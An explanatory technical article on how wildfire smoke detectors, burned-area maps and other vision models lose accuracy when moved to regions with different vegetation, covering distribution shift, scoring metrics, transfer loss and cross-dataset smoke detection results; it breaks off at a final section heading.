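# Moving wildfire detection and other vision models to regions with different vegetation

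## What the models do and what it means for them to fail in a new region

Computer vision models take an image and predict something about it, such as whether there is smoke on a hillside, whether the ground has burned, or whether an animal is a deer. They learn from images that people have labelled, and those images come from particular places. *OT on the Map* (2026), a paper on measuring differences between geographic datasets, describes a common practice of training models on regions with plenty of data and then using them in regions with little, where their accuracy often drops substantially.

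Suppose a team trains a smoke detector on FIgLib, a public collection of wildfire images from 101 fixed cameras at 30 stations in Southern California. The team then mounts the detector on a tower near Canberra, above a forest of eucalypts, the evergreen trees that dominate most native forest in Australia. Southern California is the source region, whose images trained the model, and the country around Canberra is the target region, where the team wants to use it. For *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected images in Australia, partly with a rotating camera on Mount Stromlo and partly with handheld cameras 1 to 30 km from planned burns. The backgrounds in these images differ from those in FIgLib, and the plumes may differ too.

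Some wildfire detection companies already work on more than one continent. Pano AI, a San Francisco firm, has cameras in 17 US states and in parts of Australia and Canada, according to WKNO's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). Countryman's *AI cameras spotted more than 1000 bushfires over summer* reports that the firm has more than 100 cameras in Australia. A detection system that New South Wales chose for its softwood forests was tested in the United States, South Africa and Europe, then trained on Australian conditions, according to the NSW Government's *Roll out of Australia’s largest early fire detection camera network*. Vegetation is seldom uniform even within one region. In Victoria, the new cameras will stand on private plantations, but more than 85 per cent of the land the network covers is not plantation, according to the Wangaratta Chronicle's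 *Cameras to help stop fires before they spread*.

### Four tasks

Smoke detection models use images from fixed cameras, usually on towers or hilltops. A tower can cover a radius of up to 15 km, and *Exploring State-of-the-art models for Early Detection of Forest Fires* (2025) argues that at long range it is more practical to look for the plume than for flames. Some models give one answer for the whole image, and others mark where the smoke is. Both kinds produce confidence scores, and a detection counts as an alarm when its score passes a chosen alarm threshold. Models can mistake cloud, fog and dust for smoke, and Pano AI's system once mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for a fire, so people check the alarms. In California's camera network, ALERTCalifornia, software narrows about a thousand video feeds to a couple that a specialist then examines (ASCE, 2024).

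Burned-area mapping is done during a fire or, often, after it is out. The model receives satellite images, commonly one from before the fire and one from after, and marks which ground has burned. Satellites record infrared light as well as visible colours, which helps because the char and bare soil left by a fire reflect less near-infrared light than green leaves do. The model can err by missing burned ground or by marking unburned ground as burned.

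A camera trap takes a picture when an animal sets off its sensor. A model then classifies the picture by species or as empty. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test problems in which training and test data differ, includes 203,029 of these pictures from 323 cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so all its pictures share a background, and a model can learn to rely on that background.

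Land-cover models assign each pixel or patch of a satellite image to a class such as forest, shrubland, cropland or water. Land cover is what physically lies on the ground, while land use is what people do there. The satellite task in *WILDS* is to classify land use, with classes such as school or shopping mall. Results on one type of task may not carry over to the other.

### What can change between regions

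Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular label. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between training and use:

p_source(x,y) ≠ p_target(x,y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, adopt this definition under the name "dataset shift" and then ask which part of the distribution has moved. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

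p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each kind of image, p(y) is the frequency of each class, p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the image, and p(x|y) is the distribution of images within a given class.

Covariate shift occurs when p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. This happens to the Californian detector when the background behind the plume is tall forest instead of low shrubs, since a person would still label the pictures by the same rule. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that the model can still fail because some kinds of input that are common in use were rare in training, so it learned poor estimates for them.

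A change in p(y) while each class looks the same is called label shift or prior probability shift. For example, a land-cover model might be trained in a region that is half conifer forest, then used in one where conifers look the same but cover only a twentieth of the land. Because the model has learned that conifers are common, it tends to label too many ambiguous pixels as conifer. González and colleagues note that a change in p(y) also changes p(y|x), since an ambiguous pixel is less likely to be conifer where conifers are scarce. The model's confidence scores therefore need recalibrating.

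Concept shift is a change in what the same image implies. In an evergreen eucalypt forest, a brown, leafless canopy may well mean that fire has scorched it. In a tropical forest that sheds its leaves every dry season, it usually means that the trees have shed their leaves as normal. A burned-area model that has learned the eucalypt rule will map fires there that never happened, and training it on more images from the source region will reinforce the error. Differences in definitions can also cause concept shift. If one agency counts land as forest from 10 per cent tree cover and another from 30 per cent, open woodland with cover between those thresholds will be labelled differently on each side of the border.

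Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only for cases where p(x) stays the same, which it rarely does when a model moves to a new region. The researchers also list the case where p(x) and p(y|x) change together, which in 2012 they considered too hard to solve. A team that can label images from the target region is in a better position, because those labels reflect the new p(y|x).

A shift in p(x) can be measured without labels, but detecting a change in p(y|x) requires them. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, measures the shift in p(x) by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If the classifier does little better than chance, the two sets of inputs look similar.

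Finally, the target region may contain classes that the training data lacked. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. A land-cover model from an inland temperate region has no class for mangroves, so on a tropical coast it must label them as one of its existing classes, perhaps "evergreen forest" or "wetland". Changing an alarm threshold or recalibrating the model will not add the missing class. Terms vary between papers, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, so it helps to check each paper's definitions before comparing results.

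"Region" can mean either a biome or an ecoregion. A biome is a broad class of vegetation and climate, such as boreal forest. An ecoregion is a smaller mapped area with its own plant and animal communities. The chaparral of Southern California and the mallee of southern Australia, a scrub of low eucalypts, belong to the same biome, which has dry summers and mild wet winters, but they share almost no native plant species. A model can therefore be moved within a biome and still face vegetation that was not in its training data.

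### Scores

Most scores in this field come from a table that counts a model's right and wrong answers. The table below is an invented example for a smoke detector tested on 1,000 images.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke in the image | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No smoke in the image | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of smoke images on which the model raises an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.71 here and falls sharply if either one is poor. The false alarm rate is the share of images without fire or smoke on which the model raises an alarm, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. A camera that takes one picture a minute would produce 72 false alarms a day at that rate.

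Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 93.5 per cent in this table. A model that never raised an alarm would still score 90 per cent, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare events.

Precision depends on how common smoke is, and the share of images with smoke is usually far higher in test sets than in a camera's everyday footage. If the same detector runs on 100,000 images of which only 100 show smoke, its recall is still 0.80 and its false alarm rate still 5 per cent, but it raises 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so precision falls from 0.64 to below 0.02. The drop comes entirely from the change in p(y). *AI4Fire* (2026) tests models on 112 frames with smoke and 112 without, and reports recall and the false-positive rate (another name for the false alarm rate), neither of which depends on that even split.

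Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual score for a model that marks an area. It is the area that both the model and the correct label mark, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. If the counts in the table were pixels, IoU would be 80 / (80 + 20 + 45), or 0.55, compared with an F1 of 0.71. IoU is always lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so an IoU from one paper can't be compared directly with an F1 from another.

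All these scores hold for one alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. The area under the curve, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen smoke image scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the images are ranked, so it can stay high when a model fails in a new region. If every image in the target region scores higher by the same amount than it would have in the source region, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold produces many more false alarms.

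When there are many classes, as with species in camera-trap images, researchers often report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

### When the region is simply harder

Suppose the Californian detector scores an F1 of 0.85 on new Californian images and 0.65 on Australian ones. The change of region may not explain the whole 0.20 drop, because the Australian images might be harder for any model, even one trained only on Australian images.

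Plume size alone can lower a model's score in a new region. If a model marks a square plume at the right size but 5 pixels too far to one side, IoU is 0.90 for a plume 100 pixels wide and 0.60 for one 20 pixels wide. Li and colleagues class smoke as small when it fills less than 0.5 per cent of the image. By that measure, 63.8 per cent of their Australian images show small smoke, against 15.9 per cent in Smoke5K, an older and mostly synthetic training set. All seven models they tested did better on large plumes than on small ones. Koh and colleagues make the same point about wheat heads, which are harder to tell apart where farmers sow densely. A detector from elsewhere would score lower in those fields even if distribution shift did not affect it.

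The remedy is to compare models trained in different regions on the same test images. Suppose a comparable model is trained on images from the target region. Its score on test images from that region is the target reference score. Transfer loss is the target reference score minus the source-trained model's score on the same test images. (For measures where lower is better, such as the false alarm rate, the subtraction is reversed.) Three invented target regions show how much transfer loss can differ from the simple drop. In all three cases, the source-trained model scores 0.85 on test images from its source region.

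| Target region | Source-trained model, F1 | Target reference score, F1 | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Regions A and B show the same drop of 0.20 but need different responses. Local training images could recover nearly all of the drop in B but very little of it in A, where the money might be better spent on sharper cameras or closer towers. Region C shows no drop, so a team that compared only the two F1 scores would conclude that the model had transferred perfectly, even though a local model would do clearly better. A model with a small transfer loss may still be unfit for use, because an F1 score of 0.65 may be too low for a fire agency whatever the reason for it.

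To be comparable, the reference model should be of the same type and trained on about as many images, which is difficult because the target region usually lacks images. Koh and colleagues could not meet this condition for any of their ten datasets. Where possible, they instead replaced some of the source images in the training set with target images and tested on the remaining target images. On the wheat task, the mixed model scored 63.3 per cent and the source-trained model scored 49.6 per cent. A mixed model has to fit both regions, so it may perform worse than a purely local one, which would make the measured transfer loss too small.

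Transfer loss predates these benchmarks. In *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, a study of product reviews, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) define it using error rates instead of scores. They warn that it works poorly for comparisons across many domains of unequal difficulty, so they add a ratio, the transferred model's error divided by the local model's error. With 1 − F1 as the error, the ratio is about 2.2 for region B and 3 for region C. By this ratio, the model falls furthest behind local training in region C, even though its score there shows no visible drop.

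## How vegetation and fire type change what the model sees

Before moving a model, a team can list how the target region differs from the source region and consider how each difference affects the images and the model's output. The team then knows which errors to look for and often how to fix them. Researchers have measured some of these effects on fire models. Others follow from optics or from how models learn, but have had little direct testing.

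### Smoke over light and dark ground

Thin smoke is partly transparent, so a pixel that shows a plume mixes light from the smoke with light from whatever lies behind it. *Advanced Multiple Linear Regression Based Dark Channel Prior Applied on Dehazing Image* (2021), a paper on removing haze from photographs, gives the usual formula for such a mixture:

I = Jt + A(1 − t)

I is the brightness the camera records. For a plume, J is the brightness of the background without smoke, A is the brightness of the smoke, and t is the transmission, the share of the background's light that reaches the camera. *Transmission-Guided Bayesian Generative Model for Smoke Segmentation* (Yan, Zhang and Barnes, 2023) uses transmission to train a smoke model, because thin smoke contrasts so little with its surroundings. The formula assumes that smoke mainly scatters light. That is reasonable for visible light, where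 absorption adds little according to *SmokeBench* (2025), a project that photographed the same fire scenes with and without smoke.

Subtracting J from both sides gives the contrast between the plume and the background:

I − J = (A − J)(1 − t)

In an invented example, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a thin plume has A = 0.70 and t = 0.90, so it blocks a tenth of the light from behind it. Over dark conifers with J = 0.15, the contrast is 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055. Over pale, dry grass with J = 0.55, it is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, just over a quarter as much. To match the contrast over the conifers, the smoke over the grass would have to block 37 per cent of the light. A detector trained on forested hills may therefore miss a young grass fire until its smoke thickens.

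If the background is brighter than the smoke, as a pale sky often is, the contrast becomes negative and the plume looks darker than its surroundings. A plume that rises above a ridge can therefore look lighter than the ridge but darker than the sky. The formula holds separately for red, green and blue, so grey smoke may still stand out by its colour against grass of the same brightness. The calculation shows which plumes will be harder to find, but not how far recall will drop.

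A separate paper also called *SmokeBench* (Qi, Li and Barnes, 2025) measured how much contrast matters. It tested six general-purpose models that accept both images and text on 5,046 smoke images from Southern California, then sorted the images into five equal groups by contrast, and again by plume size. It defines contrast as the difference in brightness between the plume and the background, divided by the brightness of the background. By that measure, the conifer plume above scores 0.37, in the highest group, and the grass plume scores 0.03, in the second lowest.

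| Model | Recall, lowest to highest contrast | Recall, smallest to largest plumes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 to 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.88 |

Size clearly mattered more than contrast. The paper describes the gain from higher contrast as often only 0.03 to 0.05, but three of the six models gained between 0.18 and 0.20 in its results. All the images came from one region, and detectors trained specifically on smoke may respond differently. The results therefore give some support for a link between contrast and recall, but any effect of vegetation on recall is still an inference.

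Haze between the camera and the fire lowers contrast further. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) explains that in even haze, transmission falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β measures how thick the haze is. The haze affects the plume and the ground beside it equally, so the contrast between them is also multiplied by that factor. If β is 0.1 per kilometre, the conifer plume's contrast drops from 0.055 to 0.033 at 5 km and to 0.012 at 15 km, where it is harder to see than the grass plume in clear air. A camera's useful range can therefore be shorter in a hazier target region, even if the forest looks the same as in the source region.

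### Things that look like smoke

Fog, steam and the dust behind a harvester scatter light as smoke does, so in a single image they can change the brightness of a scene in almost the same way. The common look-alikes vary from place to place, and a model may not have learned to ignore one that rarely appeared in its training images.

Even a look-alike familiar from the source region can cause more false alarms if it is more common in the target region. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 30 per cent of smoke-free images with fog and 1 per cent of those without. If fog appears in 2 per cent of the smoke-free images from the source region, the overall false alarm rate there is 1.6 per cent. If it appears in 20 per cent of those from the target region, the rate rises to 6.8 per cent, although the rate for each kind of image hasn't changed. The extra alarms will also cluster on foggy mornings,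 when the people checking them may already be busy.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two small public detectors on 4,306 test images from D-Fire, a Brazilian dataset, and examined the worst errors. For one detector, the highest-scoring images without fire included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a bedroom lamp. Its misses included a faint plume in haze and a large white plume from a power station's cooling towers. The dataset labels the cooling-tower plume as smoke, but the label is arguably wrong and the detector right. All the misses shown in the paper scored 0.00, so lowering the alarm threshold would not have caught them. These few extreme cases don't show how often such errors happen.

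A sequence of images helps distinguish smoke from fog, because they move differently. Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, collected 6,200 images of fog and "waterdogs", their term for natural phenomena shaped like smoke. They had to estimate motion between frames to keep false alarms down on these images, and with this step the false alarm rate was 0.4 per cent. *AI4Fire* tested a simpler aid, giving six general-purpose models a reference frame. The models found between 4 and 21 more of the 112 smoke frames and missed none that they had found before, but false alarm rates rose for four of them, to between 2.4 and 6.0 per cent.

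*Exploring State-of-the-art models for Early Detection of Forest Fires* lists smog and the changing sky at sunrise and sunset among the difficulties for smoke detection. A model moved to a region with more air pollution, or with cameras that face the setting sun, may therefore make errors unrelated to the vegetation.

Satellite models also have to distinguish smoke and fire from things that look like them. Andrade, Shafiei and Mehlitz (2025), in *Smoke or cloud*, trained a model to label each pixel of a weather-satellite image as smoke, cloud or neither. They first trained it on 10,726 unlabelled images from across the continental United States to expose it to smoke and cloud over many kinds of vegetation. It reached 85 per cent accuracy and an average IoU of 0.68. In *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026), a model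 for finding active fires repeatedly mistook bright land in arid regions for fire at night. Later satellite passes filtered out all but the brightest of these false detections. This is useful for mapping, but waiting for another pass delays a first warning.

### Smouldering and flaming fires

Strong heat from burning scrub lifts the smoke into a column that a camera may see above a ridge. Peat, partly decayed plant matter that builds up in waterlogged ground, often smoulders. In *Toward Generalizable Deep Learning Based Peatland Fire Detection via Walsh–Hadamard Transform*, Hamdan, Tharima and colleagues (2026) describe Malaysian peat fires as burning at low temperature and spreading below the surface, with persistent smoke and weak or no flames. A detector that relies on rising smoke columns or orange flames has fewer cues to detect in these fires.

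Smoke from peat fires is so diffuse that it is hard to outline, so the researchers divided each frame into patches and labelled each one as fire or no fire. Many of their model's errors came in cloudy and foggy scenes, where fog both resembled the smoke and hid it. The data came from only ten videos, so these errors may not be typical of peat fires elsewhere. The model performed much better after further training on peat images, which suggests that peat fires differ from ordinary wildfires in ways a model can learn.

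Low-intensity fires are also harder to detect from orbit. Andrade and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the hot-spot product from the GOES-R weather satellites misses 68 per cent of the low-intensity fires found by MODIS, a sensor on lower-orbiting satellites. A team moving a model from scrub to peat can't assume that a satellite feed will detect the fires its cameras miss.

### Background as a shortcut

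When a background feature tends to appear with one label in the training images, a model can learn to predict the label from that feature instead of from the smoke. Researchers call this a shortcut.

The Australian images that Li and colleagues collected show how a shortcut could arise. They kept only frames from periods of active burning. This suits their purpose of training models to outline smoke, because the clear parts of each frame provide smoke-free examples. But if another team used these frames as its smoke examples and took its smoke-free images from California, a model that only classifies images as "smoke" or "no smoke" could score well by distinguishing eucalypts from chaparral. It would pass a test on images from the same mixture, then raise repeated false alarms over smoke-free forest near Canberra.

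There is little direct evidence that smoke models rely on shortcuts. Hamdan, Luo and colleagues trained several models on their own dataset and tested them on another called FlameVision. One standard network's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.63, while a modified network's fell from 0.95 to 0.86. The researchers suggest that the modification reduced overfitting to textures particular to one dataset, but they did not test that explanation. They also had no target reference score, so some of the drop may have occurred because FlameVision's images are harder. One simple check for shortcuts in a smoke detector is to paint out the plume and see whether the alarm persists. Models for camera-trap images carry the same risk of shortcuts.

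### Burned ground in satellite images

Besides reducing the near-infrared light (NIR) that the ground reflects, fire usually increases the short-wave infrared (SWIR), a band of longer wavelengths that the water in green leaves absorbs. The normalised burn ratio combines the two:

NBR = (NIR − SWIR) / (NIR + SWIR)

Mapping teams often subtract the value after the fire from the value before it to get the differenced ratio, dNBR. They count a pixel as burned if its dNBR passes a chosen threshold. The reflectances below are invented, on a scale from 0 (reflects nothing) to 1 (reflects everything).

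| Pixel | NIR / SWIR before | NIR / SWIR after | NBR before | NBR after | dNBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, all burned | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.29 | 0.79 |
| Dry grassland, all burned | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Forest, 30 per cent burned | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.246 / 0.136 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Forest, drying out but unburned | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

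With a threshold of 0.27, also chosen for illustration, the map includes the burned forest but leaves out the burned grassland. The grass burned completely, but it was already dry and had little green leaf to lose. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 adds the grassland and the partly burned forest. It also marks the drying forest as burned, although no fire reached it, and no single threshold classifies all four pixels correctly.

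Some versions of the ratio are designed to correct for the vegetation before the fire. One, the relativized burn ratio, divides dNBR by the sum of the pre-fire NBR and 1.001. For the fully burned pixels in the table, this gives 0.53 in the forest and 0.19 in the grassland, which is a smaller difference than with dNBR.

*FLOGA* (Sdraka, Dimakos and colleagues, 2023) tested these ratios on 326 fires in Greece, choosing one threshold for each ratio on the training fires and applying it to other fires. dNBR found about two-thirds of the burned pixels (recall 0.67), but about two-thirds of the pixels it marked as burned were not (precision 0.34). The relativized version had almost the same F1, 0.45. All the ratios compared by land cover did worse on moors, heathland and natural grassland. Sdraka and colleagues suggest that plants already dry in summer reflect light much as burned plants or bare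 soil do. This explanation fits the invented grassland example above, but their experiment did not isolate the cause.

A model that learns from examples can do better than a threshold. The best neural network in the same study reached an F1 of 0.88 on burned pixels, using images from before and after each fire. But it learned from Greek examples of dry grass, crops and mountain shadow, so a test on more Greek fires doesn't show how it would handle savanna or boreal forest.

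Regrowth can erase the signal. Suppose new shoots bring the burned grassland to 0.22 in NIR and 0.18 in SWIR a few weeks after the fire. Its NBR is then 0.10, slightly higher than before the fire, so dNBR is negative. Plants recover at different speeds, so the same delay between fire and image may matter little in a conifer forest but hide a grass fire completely. A model can also miss a fire that burns only the undergrowth, because the satellite mostly records the unburned canopy above.

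On farmland, harvesting removes green leaves and exposes soil, which can look like burning. In one Greek scene, all four of the simpler machine-learning models that Sdraka and colleagues tried marked crops as burned. Some farmers do burn the stubble, though, so a field that looks burned after harvest may really have burned. An agency that counts only wildfires will label that field as unburned, while one that estimates smoke emissions will probably include it, so moving a model between these agencies brings concept shift. Other false detections in the Greek tests came from sea and mountain shadow, and one model also marked ground that had burned in an earlier fire.

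### What changes along with the vegetation

When vegetation differs between datasets, other things usually differ too. Li and colleagues built the MultiNatSmoke collection by combining their Australian images with public datasets from other countries. The Finnish images come from drones above four controlled burns in the summer of 2022, while the Vietnamese images come from more than forty rotating cameras on high ground. If a model trained on Californian images does badly on the Finnish ones, the cause may be the boreal forest, but it may also be the aerial view or the way the crews lit the fires.

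Viewing distance matters because a plume seen from 15 km covers a ninth of the image area it covers from 5 km. On the MultiNatSmoke test images, the best of seven models had an F1 of 0.76 for small plumes and 0.88 for large ones. But plume size probably explains little of any gap between California and Australia in these datasets, because their shares of images with small smoke are similar. The share is 60.5 per cent in SmokeSeg, an American dataset drawn mainly from Southern Californian cameras, and 63.8 per cent in the Australian set.

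A change of season can alter a background as much as a move to another region. Suppose the grass in the earlier example is green in spring, with a brightness of 0.25. The same thin plume then has a contrast of 0.045, three times its contrast over dry summer grass. A team that collects its test images in spring could wrongly conclude that the detector will work well on grassland during the fire season. Images of planned burns pose a related problem, because crews usually light these fires in mild weather, while the worst wildfires come on hot, windy days.

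Labels also vary. For MultiNatSmoke, Li and colleagues kept existing outlines and used software to turn boxes into outlines elsewhere. They then checked the results and redid about 7,000 poor ones. Even careful annotators can disagree about where thin smoke ends. If one group includes a faint outer margin that makes up a fifth of the labelled area, a model that marks everything except the margin scores an IoU of 0.80, even though it may have marked the smoke correctly by the standards of its source region.

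A team can separate some of these causes by scoring the model only on similar cases in both regions, such as plumes 5 to 10 km away on clear days.

### Likely errors and the evidence for them

In this table, "measured" means researchers compared scores across groups of images, and "examples" means they reported individual errors without measuring how common they were. "Plausible" means the mechanism makes sense but has not been tested directly on fire models.

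| Difference in the target region | Likely error | How it shows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paler ground behind the plume | Missed thin smoke | Lower recall over grass than over forest | Contrast effect measured in one region; link to vegetation plausible |
| Smaller or more distant plumes | Missed smoke, poor outlines | Recall and IoU fall as plumes shrink | Size effect measured |
| More haze | Missed distant fires | Recall falls with distance on hazy days | Examples |
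| More fog or cloud | False alarms | Alarms cluster in certain weather | Examples |
| More dust or steam | False alarms | Alarms recur near roads, fields or factories | Plausible |
| Smouldering instead of flaming fires | Missed diffuse smoke | Low scores on fires that are plainly burning | Plausible; examples of errors in fog |
| Scenery that went with one label in training | False alarms or misses | The alarm persists after someone paints out the plume | Plausible for smoke models |
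| Dry grassland or heath | Missed burns and false burns | Lower F1 on these land-cover types | Lower scores measured in Greece; cause plausible |
| Fast regrowth or partial burning | Missed burns | Recall falls as the gap between fire and image grows | Plausible |
| Harvested or deliberately burned crops | Farmland wrongly marked as burned | Errors follow field edges | Examples |
| Different labelling rules | Apparent errors | Disagreement at plume edges or over whole classes of fire | Plausible; one doubtful label reported |

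## What tests of smoke cameras in other places show

Researchers usually check whether a smoke detector transfers by training it on one public dataset and testing it on another. PyroNear, a Paris organisation, has run this kind of test on six datasets at once, which lets readers compare some causes of a low score. Its detectors run on small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers in several countries.

### How PyroNear built its dataset

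The PyroNear team collected images from public networks of wildfire cameras. It ran an already trained detector on the live images to pick out fires and difficult false alarms, and kept the images from before and after each fire as a sequence. Volunteers then drew boxes round the smoke on an online platform and cross-checked the labels. Cross-checking made the labels more accurate but left far fewer usable images. The team also added footage from its own cameras and from existing unlabelled datasets.

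A fire that the first detector missed was less likely to enter the dataset. The fires in it may therefore be easier than average for similar detectors to find, and these detectors may have higher recall on the dataset than on a working camera.

*A Real-World Benchmark for Early Wildfire Detection Using Sequential Data* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2026) presents PyroNear2025, the current version of the dataset. It has about 150,000 annotations on 50,000 images, covering 640 fires in France, Spain, Chile and the United States. In cross-dataset tests with a lightweight detector, F1 on this dataset was around 0.70. The paper describes the dataset as particularly challenging but more stable than existing ones.

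The detailed scores below come from the 2024 version, which covered 532 fires in three countries. The team had not yet added Chile.

### Six detectors on six datasets

The team used YOLOv8, a network that draws a box round each object it finds in a single image. They trained one copy on each of the six datasets, then tested every copy on test images from all six. The table gives F1, which the team preferred to measures that reward a close fit between boxes, because people disagree about where a plume ends.

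| Trained on | AiForMankind | Fuego | PyroNear | Nemo | SmokeFrames-2.4k | SmokeFrames-50k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiForMankind | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.558 | 0.379 | 0.468 | 0.263 |
| Fuego | 0.856 | 0.721 | 0.584 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.157 |
| PyroNear | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.520 | 0.465 |
| Nemo | 0.776 | 0.238 | 0.528 | 0.868 | 0.584 | 0.519 |
| SmokeFrames-2.4k | 0.502 | 0.100 | 0.178 | 0.737 | 0.828 | 0.615 |
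| SmokeFrames-50k | 0.477 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.654 | 0.576 | 0.590 |

Each column is a test set. Where the row and column names match, the training and test images come from the same dataset, so that score can serve as the column's target reference score. The F1 of 0.468 for the AiForMankind detector on SmokeFrames-2.4k looks wrong, because the team reports precision and recall of 0.550 each, which would make F1 0.550.

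The PyroNear detector was the most consistent of the six. Its lowest score was 0.465, while every other detector fell below 0.27 on at least one test set. The team reports an average F1 of 0.639 for it, the highest in the experiment.

In three of the six columns, a detector trained on another dataset beat the local one. On Fuego, for example, the PyroNear detector scored 0.822 and Fuego's own detector scored 0.721, a transfer loss of −0.101. Fuego's training images are probably too few or too alike to produce a good reference model, since a detector trained on all six datasets together scored 0.880 there. The negative loss therefore doesn't show that images from elsewhere are better than local ones.

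### Transfer loss from Nemo to PyroNear

The Nevada Smoke Detection Dataset (Nemo) contains frames from 1,073 videos from AlertWildfire, a network of wildfire cameras, according to Dataset Ninja's *NEMO Dataset*. The Nemo detector scored 0.868 on Nemo's own test images and 0.528 on PyroNear's.

PyroNear's own detector scored only 0.601 on the same test images. The drop therefore has two parts:

drop = (target reference score − transferred score) + (source score − target reference score)

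0.340 = (0.601 − 0.528) + (0.868 − 0.601) = 0.073 + 0.267

The transfer loss is 0.073, about a fifth of the drop. The other 0.267 is the gap between the scores of two detectors, each tested on images from its own dataset. That gap exists because PyroNear's images are harder, Nemo's are easier, or both.

The PyroNear team suspects that Nemo's score of 0.868 is too high because of how the dataset was divided. If frames of one fire appear in both the training and test images, a detector can do well by recognising a hillside and plume it has already seen. This would exaggerate the drop of 0.340 but not the transfer loss of 0.073, which is calculated without Nemo's own score. The transfer loss in the opposite direction is 0.264, which is Nemo's 0.868 minus the 0.604 that the PyroNear detector scored on Nemo, so any inflation in Nemo's score makes this loss too large by the same amount.

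A small loss in F1 can also hide a larger change in the type of error. These are the two detectors' full results on PyroNear's test images:

| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyroNear | 0.594 | 0.608 | 0.601 |
| Nemo | 0.685 | 0.429 | 0.528 |

The Nemo detector's alarms were correct more often than the local detector's, but it missed 57 per cent of the labelled smoke, compared with 39 per cent for the local detector. A fire agency that needs early warnings would probably care more about the 0.179 drop in recall than the 0.073 drop in F1. Lowering the alarm threshold might recover some of the lost recall, because the best threshold varied almost fivefold between the datasets.

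The newer score of around 0.70 for PyroNear2025 can't replace 0.601 in these figures because it comes from a different set of test images. The Nemo detector's score on those images might be higher or lower than 0.528.

### A larger loss within the western United States

The Nemo detector did much worse on Fuego, another dataset from cameras in the western United States. Its F1 was 0.238, compared with 0.721 for Fuego's own detector. This transfer loss of 0.483 is more than six times the loss on PyroNear, which includes fires on another continent.

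Plume size is the most obvious difference between the two American datasets. The average box around the smoke covers 7.3 per cent of the image in Nemo and 0.175 per cent in Fuego. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square box of average size would be 389 pixels wide in Nemo and 60 in Fuego. The Nemo detector's precision on Fuego was still 0.840, but its recall was 0.139, so it missed about six in seven plumes.

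The results suggest that each detector learned to find plumes of the sizes in its training images. Small plumes are harder to find, but that can't fully explain the results, because the Fuego detector also did badly on Nemo's large plumes, with an F1 of 0.251 and a recall of 0.198. If size affected only how hard the images were, a detector that could find Fuego's small plumes should have found Nemo's large ones easily.

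The same pattern runs through the whole table. The PyroNear team noticed that detectors transferred better between datasets with similar box sizes. It put the average box at very roughly 1 per cent of the image in AiForMankind, Fuego and PyroNear, and roughly 10 per cent in Nemo and the two SmokeFrames datasets. Averaging the transfer losses in the table by these groups gives the following:

| Training and test datasets | Pairs | Average transfer loss |
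|---|---|---|
| Both with small boxes | 6 | −0.02 |
| Both with large boxes | 6 | 0.15 |
| Small boxes in training, large in testing | 9 | 0.39 |
| Large boxes in training, small in testing | 9 | 0.36 |

The averages depend on the reference scores, several of which are doubtful. The team suspects that the high scores of Nemo and SmokeFrames on their own test images are inflated, which would make the losses on those datasets look larger. The last row of the table avoids that problem because all its test images come from AiForMankind, Fuego or PyroNear, and its average loss is still 0.36.

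The two groups probably differ in more than box size. The datasets with large boxes may also share camera settings or labelling practices. For instance, cameras in SmokeFrames-50k sometimes turned to centre a plume, which would bias a detector towards smoke in the middle of the picture. The experiment also did not control for the number of training images, which varies between the datasets.

Labels caused some of the errors too. The boxes in SmokeFrames-50k came from a partly automatic process, and nobody checked them. The team found that its detector marked some fires in earlier frames than the labels did, so these correct detections counted as false alarms. This could be one reason no detector scored above 0.615 on that dataset.

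In the SmokeBench test of general-purpose models, described earlier, recall rose steeply with plume size although the region did not change, which is some evidence that plume size matters.

### A video method that helped on only one set of fires

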